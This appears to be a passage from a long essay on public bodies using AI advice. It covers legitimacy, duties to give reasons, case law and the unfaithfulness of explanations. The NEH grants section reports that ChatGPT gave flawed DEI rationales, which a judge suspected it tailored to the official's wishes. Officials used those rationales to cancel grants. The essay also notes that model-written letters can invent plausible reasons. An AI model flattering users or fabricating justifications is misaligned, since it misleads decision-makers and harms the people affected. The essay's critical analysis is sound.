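A model can also repeat one mistake across a whole caseload. Suppose 100 officials each decide 1,000 claims a year, and 2 per cent of each official's claims involve a stay in hospital. An official who misapplies the rule on hospital stays will get 20 claims wrong. A model that drafts all 100,000 decisions and misapplies the same rule will get 2,000 wrong if nobody corrects the error.

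Huq replies that an authority can correct a machine centrally, whereas it has to retrain officials one by one. The administrative Turing test might also reveal the mistake, because about 200 of those 2,000 claims would have a human draft for comparison. It is less likely to reveal a pattern that is visible only across many letters. Abril Arteaga (2025), in *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, compared the choices of 277 recruiters in Quito with those of AI teams. The AI teams were more consistent but chose very differently from the recruiters. An authority would have to compare overall results as well as pairs of drafts to find such differences.

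Another difficulty is that a fluent draft may pass the test even though its reasons had nothing to do with the model's recommendation. Defenders can reply that the federal judges also left out what had influenced them. Parity would require the law to treat such omissions the same way whether they come from a human or an AI, though it leaves open whether the law should tolerate them at all.

Even so, an official loses the discipline of drafting reasons if a model writes them for her. Ascher warns that agencies may be tempted to treat language models as the decision-makers because the models generate rationales.

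One reply is that officials could decide first and use AI only for the writing. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports on a 2026 experiment in which judges used a tool called JudgeGPT. In about a fifth of their requests, the judges asked it to evaluate decisions or draft reasoning on its own. Judges who received training were more likely to decide the case themselves and use the tool only to write up their reasoning. A judge who works this way can compare the draft with her own reasons and correct it. Ms K.'s official could not do this with a letter explaining the model's score.

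## The case that democratic legitimacy needs reasons the public can assess

Suppose a legislature passed an act allowing benefits agencies to suspend payments based on a fraud score alone. Ms K.'s suspension would be lawful unless a constitution or treaty forbade it. People could still ask whether the state had any right to treat her that way, which is a question about legitimacy. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher describes legitimacy as the property that public decision-making must have to exercise rightful authority over people.

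"Legitimacy" also has a descriptive use. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, treats it as a widespread belief that power is exercised rightfully, and cites a definition under which the belief counts "whether warranted or not". Philosophers call the right to exercise power normative legitimacy, and people's belief in that right perceived legitimacy. A government can have either without the other. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that theorists of automated decisions often mistake public acceptance for legitimacy, and so never ask why the people who control a system are entitled to decide.

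Several theorists argue that a public body lacks normative legitimacy, or has less of it, if people cannot know and assess its reasons for using power over them. Political theorists call this requirement publicity, but they disagree about how much people need to know and who is entitled to know it.

### An argument from power

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, sets out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

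1. Governments and companies use AI systems to govern people, which gives them power over those people.
2. Such power is normally permissible only if its holders use it for justified ends, follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it.
3. Power meets the standards of procedure and authority only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out that it does.
4. They can find this out only if the holders of power can explain how they make decisions.
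5. Anyone who governs with AI therefore owes the community explanations.

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs when they cannot do the same in return. He thinks it always needs justification, because it exposes people to wrongful interference, places some above others and takes control away from the community. Good results do not usually remove these objections. For example, people who live under a wise and kindly dictator still have a good reason to overthrow him.

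The third premise makes secrecy and inscrutability a problem. Lazar supports it with a story about a town that lets a computer choose 100 residents at random as litter constables. The computer notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. She may be a genuine constable, but she cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority over you. He also compares authorising a government with giving consent, which is worth little if you do not know what you are consenting to.

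The story is convincing about who holds power. It is less helpful on how much the public must know about each decision, since a constable with a badge might still give a poor reason for her order, or none. On that question, Lazar argues that people cannot hold officials to the rules unless they can tell whether officials followed them.

### Why the inner workings may not matter

In Lazar's view, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person affected. The community needs to be able to obtain an explanation of any decision, but officials need not explain every decision separately, and an explanation of the whole decision system will often be enough. Lazar does not think the public needs a technical account of how a complex model operates. Where publication would help people to cheat, officials can explain the system in confidence to elected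 representatives.

Most of what citizens need to check lies outside the model. They should be able to learn which rules the system applies, what data its developers trained it on, whether it treats similar people alike, who made the important design choices and on whose authority. Lazar's example is Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. An explanation of the system's decisions showed that it averaged people's incomes, a rule that should not have been used. But a person can write down that rule, so the scandal is weak evidence about models that find their own patterns.

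Citizens can test some features of a learned model without examining its inner workings. Lazar wants to know, for instance, whether engineers chose arbitrarily between models that perform about equally well but treat particular people differently. Suppose Ms K.'s agency trained ten versions of its fraud model, each correct on 85 per cent of the claims it flagged, and seven versions flagged Ms K. while three did not. People could see, without understanding how any of the ten worked, that her suspension depended partly on which version the agency happened to install.

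Some of Lazar's other demands are harder to meet from outside the system. He wants power to follow clear rules that people know in advance. Ms K.'s agency can publish its rule that it suspends payments on scores above 0.75, but nobody can tell claimants what produces such a score, so the rule does not help them comply. Lazar also wants evidence that a system responds to features relevant to the decision.

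Lazar partly concedes the difficulty by comparing reliance on inscrutable AI to reliance on astrology. In his example, a person bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does well. She governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Similarly, a community that relies on models even AI scientists cannot understand is less self-governing than it could be. Because Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, he can hold that a well-documented but inscrutable system may be acceptable and that an intelligible one would be better.

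### Reasons addressed to the person

Other theories of publicity start from the people who must obey decisions. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a just state must treat people as equals and let them see that it does, because people disagree about justice and tend to misjudge one another's interests. Theorists who apply this idea to officials require each decision to rest on accessible reasons that connect the law with the facts of the case. On this view, the police may fine a driver whose car they measured above the speed limit, but not for owning a model of car that statistics associate with speeding. Ms K.'s score is more like the model of car than the measured speed.

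Mashaw's *Reasoned Administration* (2007), written before public bodies made much use of machine learning, argues that elections alone cannot make officials' decisions legitimate. In the United States, Congress creates the agencies and the president appoints their heads, so an official's authority can in theory be traced back to the voters. Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, calls this connection "notoriously thin" because officials have so much discretion that their decisions seldom express anything the voters chose. For another basis for officials' authority, Mashaw turns to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought bureaucracies are legitimate because they promise to use power on the basis of knowledge. According to Mashaw, the reasons officials give are the only evidence that they have used their special knowledge.

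That last step is weaker now than it was in 2007, because a tested model's record of accuracy is another kind of evidence that a decision rests on knowledge. A defender of Ms K.'s agency could accept everything Mashaw takes from Weber and still prefer that record to stated reasons.

Mashaw's deeper argument applies even to advice with a record of accuracy. He thinks a democracy must treat each person as someone who can weigh reasons and join in arguments about policy. A person who disagrees with a decision can still accept it as legitimate if she can see how it might serve a purpose the community shares. Exercising authority over her without giving reasons treats her as an object. Mashaw's later book, *Reasoned Administration and Democratic Legitimacy*, even argues that reasoned administration is truer to democratic values than lawmaking by courts or legislatures.

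Mashaw answers critics who feared the burden of giving reasons by quoting Justice Thurgood Marshall of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in a 1972 dissent that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist". The case concerned a teacher whose university had not renewed his contract. Marshall could assume that somebody at the university knew why, but nobody can assume the same about Ms K.'s agency.

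### Rule by algorithm and a less intelligible public life

The philosopher John Danaher worries about what happens as such decisions become more common. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in them. The term also covers systems that only advise officials.

Danaher's argument adapts one by the philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know most. Estlund argues that being better at achieving good results does not entitle people to hold power, because citizens must be able to understand and accept the grounds on which others rule them. Danaher applies this argument to algorithms instead of experts. He argues that people must be able to take part in and understand a procedure for it to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens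 legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding.

Danaher thinks this can happen gradually and for good reasons. He describes Amazon warehouses where an algorithm assigns each item to any shelf with space, so very different products sit side by side. This reduces waste and speeds up stock turnover, and the workers understand its purpose, but they can no longer find anything without the algorithm's directions. He fears that officials and citizens could come to depend on public systems in the same way.

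Danaher also thinks that people need to be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax authority's system uses, not just know that it picks out those most likely to evade tax. They do not need a very detailed account. He acknowledges that catching tax evaders pays for public services, and that a carefully built system might avoid some of the prejudices of human officials. He therefore doubts that governments should simply dismantle these systems, but he is pessimistic about finding a way to keep them that fully preserves participation and understanding.

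One reply to Danaher is that opacity does harm only when it stops people from exercising rights, for example by leaving them unable to appeal, and that a state could protect those rights in other ways. Sarid and Ben-Zvi think people would still lose the ability to find out how the conditions of their lives work. Weber wrote that the modern world had become "disenchanted", meaning that people believed they could find this out if they wished to, even if they never bothered. With inscrutable algorithms they could not, because no amount of study would reveal the grounds for a prediction.

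Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that if agencies refuse benefits, bail and visas on the basis of inscrutable AI predictions often enough, everyone will know somebody it has happened to, and people will begin to experience government as a force they cannot understand. They call this the "re-enchantment of the artificial", and note that people online already describe themselves as "blessed by the algorithm". They present it as a possible danger, and cannot say how much use of AI would bring it about. This is the most speculative argument in this group. Most of their evidence comes from people's dealings with private technology, and many people already find bureaucracy baffling when no AI is involved.

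### Legitimacy from results, elections and expertise

People who reject the publicity requirement can appeal to results. A benefits agency exists to pay those who are entitled and refuse those who are not, and an agency that does this better seems to have a better claim to its power. Danaher objects that if only results counted, a state could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever this produced more accurate verdicts. His objection defeats the view that only results count, but few people hold that view. He prefers a mixed account, in which both results and procedures contribute to legitimacy, so accuracy can make up for some loss of understanding.

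The argument from results is strongest when people would fare worse without the model. If officials working alone would wrongly suspend twice as many people, a critic who wants to abolish the model because it gives no reasons has to justify the extra mistakes to the people who would suffer them. An agency could avoid this problem by using the model only to choose whom to investigate, but it may not have enough investigators to do so.

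Control by elected representatives is another possible source of legitimacy. A parliament could debate this fraud model, cap the share of innocent people it may flag, require yearly reports on its results and withdraw permission if the results were poor. This would connect the model to voters much more closely than the link Mashaw calls thin, and more closely still if the public helped write the rules for such systems, as Abiri proposes. But these controls would not show voters which kinds of people the model flags. A majority may also accept a tool whose mistakes fall on a small group of claimants. Lazar would add that parliament's permission gives little legitimacy unless its members understand what they are permitting.

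The third defence is that people already accept expertise they do not understand. A patient will sensibly choose a treatment that works better, for unknown reasons, over one that doctors can explain. Lazar agrees about the patient but thinks her case is special, because researchers can test the treatment in controlled trials, patients generally have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same outcome. Many public decisions lack these features. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts a new offence, nobody can find out what that defendant would have done if released.

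Ms K.'s case falls between the two. Investigators can establish whether a claim was wrongful, so the agency can partly test its model. But the agency's interests differ from Ms K.'s, because it saves money whenever it stops a payment, even by mistake.

### Where the theories disagree about Ms K.

Lazar thinks that if Ms K. did commit fraud, she may have no valid complaint of her own, because stopping her payments was justified in substance. The rest of the public would still have one, since officials used power in the public's name without following a proper procedure. Mashaw, like Sarid and Ben-Zvi, would probably say the state wronged Ms K. herself, guilty or not, by giving her nothing she could weigh or answer.

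They also disagree about whether a good public account of the fraud model would be enough. Lazar comes closest to accepting one, because he allows officials to explain a system instead of individual decisions. However, his procedural standards include letting a person see the evidence and reasons behind an adverse decision and defend herself. The agency could therefore explain its model well enough to satisfy the public and still not meet those standards in Ms K's case. Danaher would ask for the factors behind the scores, which the agency cannot supply.

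Some theorists who build on Christiano accept an opaque system if the state has publicly given its reasons for introducing it, and if people can appeal to a body that uses no such system and gives reasons. On their view, an appeal officer could make the whole process legitimate by investigating Ms K.'s claim, but not by only looking up the score again. This compromise is practical, but it leaves Ms K. without an income while she waits.

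The theorists largely agree about the undeclared bank account. Sarid and Ben-Zvi expressly exempt from their criticism predictions that people can verify for themselves, and a letter that cites the account and the rule would give Ms K. the kind of reason Mashaw has in mind. Lazar would also want to know how the system chose whose bank accounts to look for, because citizens cannot otherwise tell whether it treats similar people alike. That question matters more to the public than to Ms K.

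### Experiments on trust

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested whether transparency makes people trust public decisions that involve algorithms. He used two invented scenarios, a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud, to compare accessibility (whether outsiders can access the algorithm) with explainability (whether people receive an explanation they can follow). Explainability had the stronger effect on trust, and part of that effect extended to trust in the human official as well as the algorithm. The effects differed between the scenarios, so they may depend on the kind of decision.

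*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) again found that explanations raised trust but, unlike Grimmelikhuijsen's study, found that accessibility also remained important. FORRT's entry on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, part of a public record of replications, therefore lists the outcome as mixed.

Two experiments on police systems that make recommendations to citizens produced a more awkward result. In the first, some of the 717 participants were told how the procedure worked, why the system made its recommendation, or both. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an early summary of the research, reported a "major increase" in trust from having an explanation and little difference between the types. The second experiment, with 1,005 participants, added instructions on what a person could do to get the result they wanted. The summary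 called their effect "limited but real".

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that explanations of any form strengthened trust, including trusting behaviour. It suggests that people may respond to seeing the government make an effort, whatever the explanation contains. If so, Ms K.'s agency could raise trust by describing its model in general terms, even if the description gave her no way to contest her score.

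Trust still matters because, as Abiri points out, a government whose people do not believe in its authority has to depend on surveillance and force. But the experiments cannot show whether that belief is justified. They varied the type of explanation people received, and an agency could presumably gain trust with a false one. For example, one agency might honestly tell claimants that 15 in every 100 flags are mistaken and that it cannot explain why their claims were flagged, while another sends a warm, specific letter that a language model has made up. If the second agency's claimants trust it more, it would score higher on legitimacy in a survey, even though they know less about how it treats them.

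Even Lazar, who thinks that equality depends partly on how people understand their relations with one another, requires that citizens be able to reach a justified understanding of how officials use power over them, not just a feeling of understanding. A survey could help test for justified understanding by asking people what they learned from an explanation and checking their answers against what the agency did.

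## Must the stated reasons be the ones that produced the decision?

An agency may well gain claimants' trust by sending them letters with specific reasons that a language model made up. Whether this is lawful depends on how courts treat reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. Judges in the United States, England and Canada generally reject reasons that a public body composed after it had decided, which suggests that the real reasons matter. That is hard to reconcile with how seldom they let anyone investigate what officials were thinking, which means a false reason can survive if an official wrote it down early enough.

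### Reasons that arrive too late

The American rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility company bought shares in it while it was reorganising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The SEC found no fraud, and relied on what it took to be the courts' own rules about people in positions of trust. The US Supreme Court held that those rules did not go that far. The SEC also defended its order in court by citing its experience of company reorganisations, but the justices would not uphold the order on that ground because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order. The SEC then reconsidered, reached the same result and gave its experience as the reason, and the court upheld that decision in 1947.

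The first ruling mattered even though the managers lost in the end, because its purpose was to make the SEC itself take responsibility for the reason. Congress had given the power to the SEC, not to its lawyers. The Canadian judge in *Safarian* did much the same when he refused to consider a lawyer's argument that was better than anything in the visa officer's notes.

English judges follow a similar rule with more exceptions. According to Sales, a body that had to give reasons when it made its decision ordinarily cannot add to or change them later, particularly if no record from the time supports the new version. Judges worry that even an honest official will reshape her reasons to answer the challenge. When a body gave no reasons at the time, however, courts have sometimes considered an explanation in later letters. They have also declined to quash decisions because the body gave adequate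 reasons before the hearing and sending the matter back would have served no purpose.

Sales thinks courts should in principle be more open to such later explanations when a public body has used an automated system. Producing reasons on the spot will often be difficult for these systems, and requiring it could remove the speed that made them attractive. But he adds that judges should still examine later reasons with care, especially if the official responsible for the system cannot explain why it reached its result.

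His suggestion works best for systems that record their steps. If software refused a claim because the applicant's income was above a limit, a clerk can find that reason in the log a month later and report it accurately. The log of an inscrutable model contains no such reason. If Ms K.'s agency wrote to her a month after the suspension to say that two late reports had raised her score, somebody would have had to work that out afterwards by another method, and might have got it wrong. The caveat therefore seems to cover nearly every case of inscrutable advice, and the greater openness would mostly benefit simpler systems.

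### Judges' reluctance to question officials

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Secretary of Agriculture had set maximum charges for agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. At the trial, the agents' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the evidence and which subordinates he had consulted. The US Supreme Court said this should never have happened, because nobody may cross-examine a judge about how she reached her judgment, and administrators deserve the same respect. But in the experiment that Posner and Saran later repeated with GPT-4o, sympathy apparently influenced federal judges and none of them mentioned it, which makes the comparison with judges less reassuring.

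English courts reach a similar position by rarely ordering disclosure. According to Sales, a claimant who wants documents to contradict a public body's account usually needs to have something already that suggests the account is inaccurate. The Canadian judge in *Mehrara* was equally reluctant, calling an officer's thoughts only marginally relevant.

Courts have sensible grounds for this. Officials might speak less frankly to colleagues if a court could later question them about it, and ministers could spend much of their time as witnesses. But as a result, courts are better at checking when an official gave a reason than whether it was the real one. An official who acts on a score and writes down a different reason the same afternoon has not obviously broken the rule in *Chenery*, and *Morgan* makes it hard for the claimant to discover the real reason.

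### The census case

American judges make an exception to *Morgan* when there is strong evidence of bad faith. The best-known example is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Documents that emerged during the lawsuit showed that Ross had wanted the question since shortly after he took office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

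The US Supreme Court accepted that an official may want a policy first and look for support afterwards, and may have unstated reasons as well as the stated one. Ross's explanation failed because it was the only one he had given and the evidence showed that it had not been a real reason. The court sent the matter back by five votes to four, although it thought the evidence before Ross could have supported adding the question. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the court had never before struck down a decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

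This ruling fits the version of Ms K.'s case in which the official searches the file for something to put in the letter. The official may lawfully start with the score and then look for evidence of fraud. But if she cites the two late reports, for which the agency normally sends only a warning, her reasons look contrived. Ms K. would need evidence of that, and AI advice could help her get it, because a computer log might show that the official saw the flag at 10.02 and first opened the record of late reports at 10.05. A colleague's hint leaves no such record. Disclosing the log would not explain the score, but it also would not discourage officials from speaking frankly to each other, so the usual arguments for *Morgan* apply to it only weakly.

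### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The US case about the humanities grants that officials cancelled with ChatGPT's help shows what a court can find when it looks behind an official letter. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, books and museum projects. In April 2025, the holders of more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, received notices that their funding had ended. Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal trial court in Manhattan used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct what had happened in her ruling of 7 May 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

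President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) then took over the review. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

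Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short project descriptions from the staff's spreadsheet, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and followed by an explanation. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

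ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, with an explanation that summarised the project and added "#DEI". It also answered yes for a plan to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity, equity and inclusion. It answered yes for discussions about the war service of Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would read war literature, on the grounds that the programme "focuses on veterans".

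McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had given Fox the answer it inferred Fox wanted. She based this on the poor quality of the explanations and the known tendency of such tools to invent things, and had no direct evidence. But asking whether a project relates "at all" to an undefined idea does encourage a yes.

By statute, the power to award NEH grants belongs to the chairperson, who must take advice from an expert council. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, received a list of grants with a column headed "DEI Rationale". Nobody told him that ChatGPT had been involved, and he later testified that he did not think AI was appropriate for choosing which grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him some of the rationales during his testimony, he disowned them. One rationale was that a project to digitise antique books with movable flaps would promote inclusivity. McDonald replied that this "mischaracterizes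 the grant".

He had noticed some of the problems at the time. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that a project should keep its money if its own rationale showed no connection with DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

The notices mentioned none of these rationales. Fox drafted the notices and sent them with McDonald's typed signature. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with its terms, and that the NEH was redirecting money to further the president's agenda. Fox and Cavanaugh had not checked whether any recipient had broken the terms. A scholar who received this notice was therefore given different reasons from those in the spreadsheet, and nobody knew why ChatGPT had answered yes.

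### How the court found out

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon held that she could not review the cancellations without the material that actually informed them. She later compared the situation to the census case, in which the US Supreme Court insisted on "genuine justifications" and warned that accepting contrived ones would make judicial review an empty ritual. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. The government tried to withhold 96 others as privileged, but the court ordered it to hand those over too, according to *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case.

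The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, on the companion case, reports that McDonald had set the messaging app Signal to delete his messages after "a matter of days". McMahon declined to penalise the government for the lost messages, because the plaintiffs could prove their case without them and had not shown that anyone meant to withhold evidence. If the spreadsheets and emails had not survived, a judge might have had only the generic notices to review.

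### What the ruling decided

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs, finding that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because DOGE had picked out 1,057 grants for their supposed connection with DEI and the others for their association with the Biden administration. The cancellations also violated the equal protection guarantee that US courts find in the Fifth Amendment, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select projects. Finally, they exceeded DOGE's powers, since no statute allowed its staff to choose or cancel NEH grants.

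The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon answered that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE's staff had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept after reading a rationale and disagreeing with it. She compared the government to a lawyer who blames AI for invented cases in a brief. She held that once officials adopt an AI system's classifications in an official action, those classifications are the government's own under the Constitution.

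The government's lawyers also said the cancellations had served to reward merit and reduce waste. McMahon found no evidence that merit had played any meaningful role in DOGE's choices. She gave no weight to McDonald's later claim that he had been "the final decider", because his own emails contradicted it.

Some of the plaintiffs also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious under the APA, which is the claim closest to the duty to give reasons. But two emergency orders of the US Supreme Court in 2025 suggested that ordinary federal courts may be unable to hear such claims about cancelled grants, because contract claims for money belong in the separate Court of Federal Claims. The plaintiffs conceded that these orders appeared to rule out their APA claim, but preserved it for appeal. McMahon did not decide the claim, because success on it would not have changed the remedy.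 The case therefore does not establish whether a 20-word answer from ChatGPT could ever be the satisfactory explanation that *State Farm* requires.

McMahon permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations, though she did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August.

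The grounds on which the plaintiffs won also help explain why they learned so much. To decide whether officials cancelled a grant because of its viewpoint, a court must find out why they cancelled it. In an ordinary APA case, it can usually stop at the reasons the agency gave. Someone who can plausibly allege discrimination will therefore probably find out more about an agency's use of AI than Ms K., who complains only that nobody has explained her score.

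### How the five positions apply to the grants

None of the five positions supports the way DOGE used these rationales, but they object to different things.

Defenders of the argument from reliability would object that nobody tested ChatGPT for this task. Nobody could have tested it properly without a definition of DEI, because there was no right answer to score it against. But even if Fox had written a precise definition and ChatGPT had applied it correctly 99 per cent of the time, that would not have made the cancellations lawful, because DOGE would still have been cancelling grants for their viewpoint. Coglianese and Lehr can accept this, since they require a lawful purpose as well as accuracy. An agency could still report an accuracy figure without revealing an unlawful purpose, so courts would need some other way to discover one.

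If an official's own reasons are enough, the official with legal authority must have some. McDonald could not explain why DOGE had kept a grant for encyclopaedia entries on revolutionary Virginia while cancelling others. McMahon concluded that someone who cannot explain such differences does not exercise meaningful authority. Fox did have reasons. He testified that a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI" because it focused on marginalised female voices. This was his own view and matched ChatGPT's output, but it was an unlawful ground, and he had no power to cancel the grant. The position would be harder to defend if McDonald had put a plausible sentence about the agency's priorities into each letter. Under its strictest version, the court would then have examined only that sentence, and the spreadsheets would have stayed hidden.

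EU law did not apply in New York, but the notices would fail the test in Fink's account of it even if nobody had had an improper motive, because a scholar could not tell from her notice what to dispute. The rationales would have been more useful to her. Anyone who reads the one about plastics can see that it does not connect the project with diversity, whereas a bare "Yes" would have hidden the mistake. Asking a language model for reasons can therefore expose bad advice, but only if the flaws in those reasons are noticeable.

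The ruling gives some support to people who want the same standard for humans and AI, since McMahon held the government responsible just as she would have if a clerk had written the rationales. The discrimination also didn't begin with ChatGPT. Before his first meeting with the NEH's leaders, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and had sorted grants into lists, including one called "Craziest Grants". But equal treatment would also extend the protection of *Morgan* to officials who use AI. If courts ordinarily accept a human official's stated reason without asking what led to it, they would do the same when a chatbot's advice led to it.

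For theorists of legitimacy, the main problem would be that people could not find out who was using power over them. Their letters came from an acting chair who had not made the decision, and even the NEH's chief information officer told one of them that staff "didn't realize it was happening". This resembles Lazar's story of the litter constable who cannot prove her authority. Better-written reasons would not have helped, because Congress had given the power to someone else.

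The NEH case was easier than many future ones will be, because the criterion was unlawful and many of the rationales were obviously poor. Suppose Ms K.'s agency buys software that attaches an explanation to every score, and hers is attributed to two late reports. The official believes the explanation, checks the dates of the reports and cites them in the letter. Because the official recorded her actual reason when she made the decision, neither *Chenery* nor the census ruling gives Ms K. much of an objection. But if the explanation is wrong, the letter will misstate what raised the score, even though it accurately reports the official's reasoning.

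## Do AI explanations show why the system advised as it did?

Software can attach an explanation to almost any AI output, including Ms K.'s score. The explanation's value depends mainly on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes what produced the output. A faithful explanation could help Ms K. find a wrong entry in her file, or help a court discover that the score depended on something unlawful, while an unfaithful one would lead them both to argue about the wrong fact.

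Developers can attribute part of a score to each fact that went into it, or work out which changes to those facts would have altered the outcome. Language models can also write out their reasoning in prose. These explanations fail in different ways, so a public body can't use them interchangeably.

### Dividing a score among the facts

Feature attribution gives each fact in a file, known as a feature, a share of the credit for the output. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among players who had contributed unequally. Here the features are the players and the score is the winnings. The share of feature *i* is

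$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the full set of *n* features, and *S* is any group of features without feature *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average score when the features in *S* have Ms K.'s values and the others take values from other people's files. The expression in square brackets is the change in this average when feature *i* joins the group. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is the average change over every order in which the features could join.

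Suppose the agency's model uses only three features: Ms K.'s two late reports, her recent change of address and her declared earnings of €620 a month. The agency runs the model with every combination of these features.

| Features set to Ms K.'s values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Late reports | 0.45 |
| Earnings | 0.29 |
| Address | 0.25 |
| Late reports and earnings | 0.57 |
| Late reports and address | 0.49 |
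| Earnings and address | 0.53 |
| All three | 0.81 |

The three features (late reports, earnings and address) can be added in six orders. The late reports raise the score by 0.24 in the two orders where they come first and by 0.28 in the two where they come last. In the other two they come second, and raise it by 0.28 after earnings and by 0.24 after the address. These six figures average 0.26. The same calculation gives 0.20 for earnings and 0.14 for the address. Adding the three shares to the average claim's score of 0.21 gives Ms K.'s score of 0.81.

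A real model may use far more features. Thirty features have more than a billion combinations, so software often estimates the shares from a sample of them, and running it again on the same file can give slightly different figures.

With this result, Ms K. knows which entry to dispute if she reported late only once. But the attribution explains her score without showing that she did anything wrong. The late reports raised the score because they were common among past claims that investigators found wrongful. The agency normally issues a warning for two late reports, so even a perfectly faithful attribution may identify a fact that does not legally justify the suspension.

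### Different reasons for the same score

The agency's supplier might use a simpler method, which replaces one feature at a time with other people's values and records how far the score falls. In the table, replacing Ms K.'s late reports lowers her score by 0.28, replacing her change of address lowers it by 0.24, and replacing her earnings lowers it by 0.32, so her earnings are now the main factor.

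Both calculations are correct. They differ because Ms K.'s earnings and her recent move raise the score much more together than separately. The removal method attributes the whole joint effect to each factor, while the Shapley method splits it between them. If the letter names only the main factor, the factor it names will depend on which method the agency's software uses.

Such disagreements are common in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 means they ranked the features identically. It points out that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so their disagreement is unsurprising. That is a good defence of the mathematics, but a claimant who reads "main factor" in a letter won't know which quantity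 the agency means.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared Shapley values with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a system's behaviour around one case. Across 100 test cases from a credit-risk system, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important features. However, home ownership, which LIME ranked first, came eleventh in the Shapley ranking. *XALIGN* (2026) compared three explanation methods and found that they can even disagree about whether a fact counted for or against someone.

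The explanation also depends on which model the agency uses. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the three most important features in pairs of models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, at least one of the three features differed, and in 8 per cent the models had none in common. In one example, sex was among the top three for only one of the models, so an auditor would have suspected discrimination in that model but not in the other, although both made the same predictions.

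A routine change to the data can alter a system's explanations while leaving most of its predictions the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined what happens when developers sort people's ages into bands. The predicted outcome changed in only 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of cases, but the Shapley attributions used to explain the predictions changed materially in a large majority. An agency could make such a change during an update and find that most of its letters now gave different reasons for the same decisions.

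An attribution is therefore weak support for a statement that Ms K. lost her payments because of her late reports. It is more useful to an investigator, who has good grounds to look for discrimination if nationality ranks high under several methods. A low rank is weaker evidence that there was none, because other features, such as an address, may carry much of the same information.

### What would have had to be different

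A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without explaining how the model works internally. The Court of Justice of the EU suggested something similar in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

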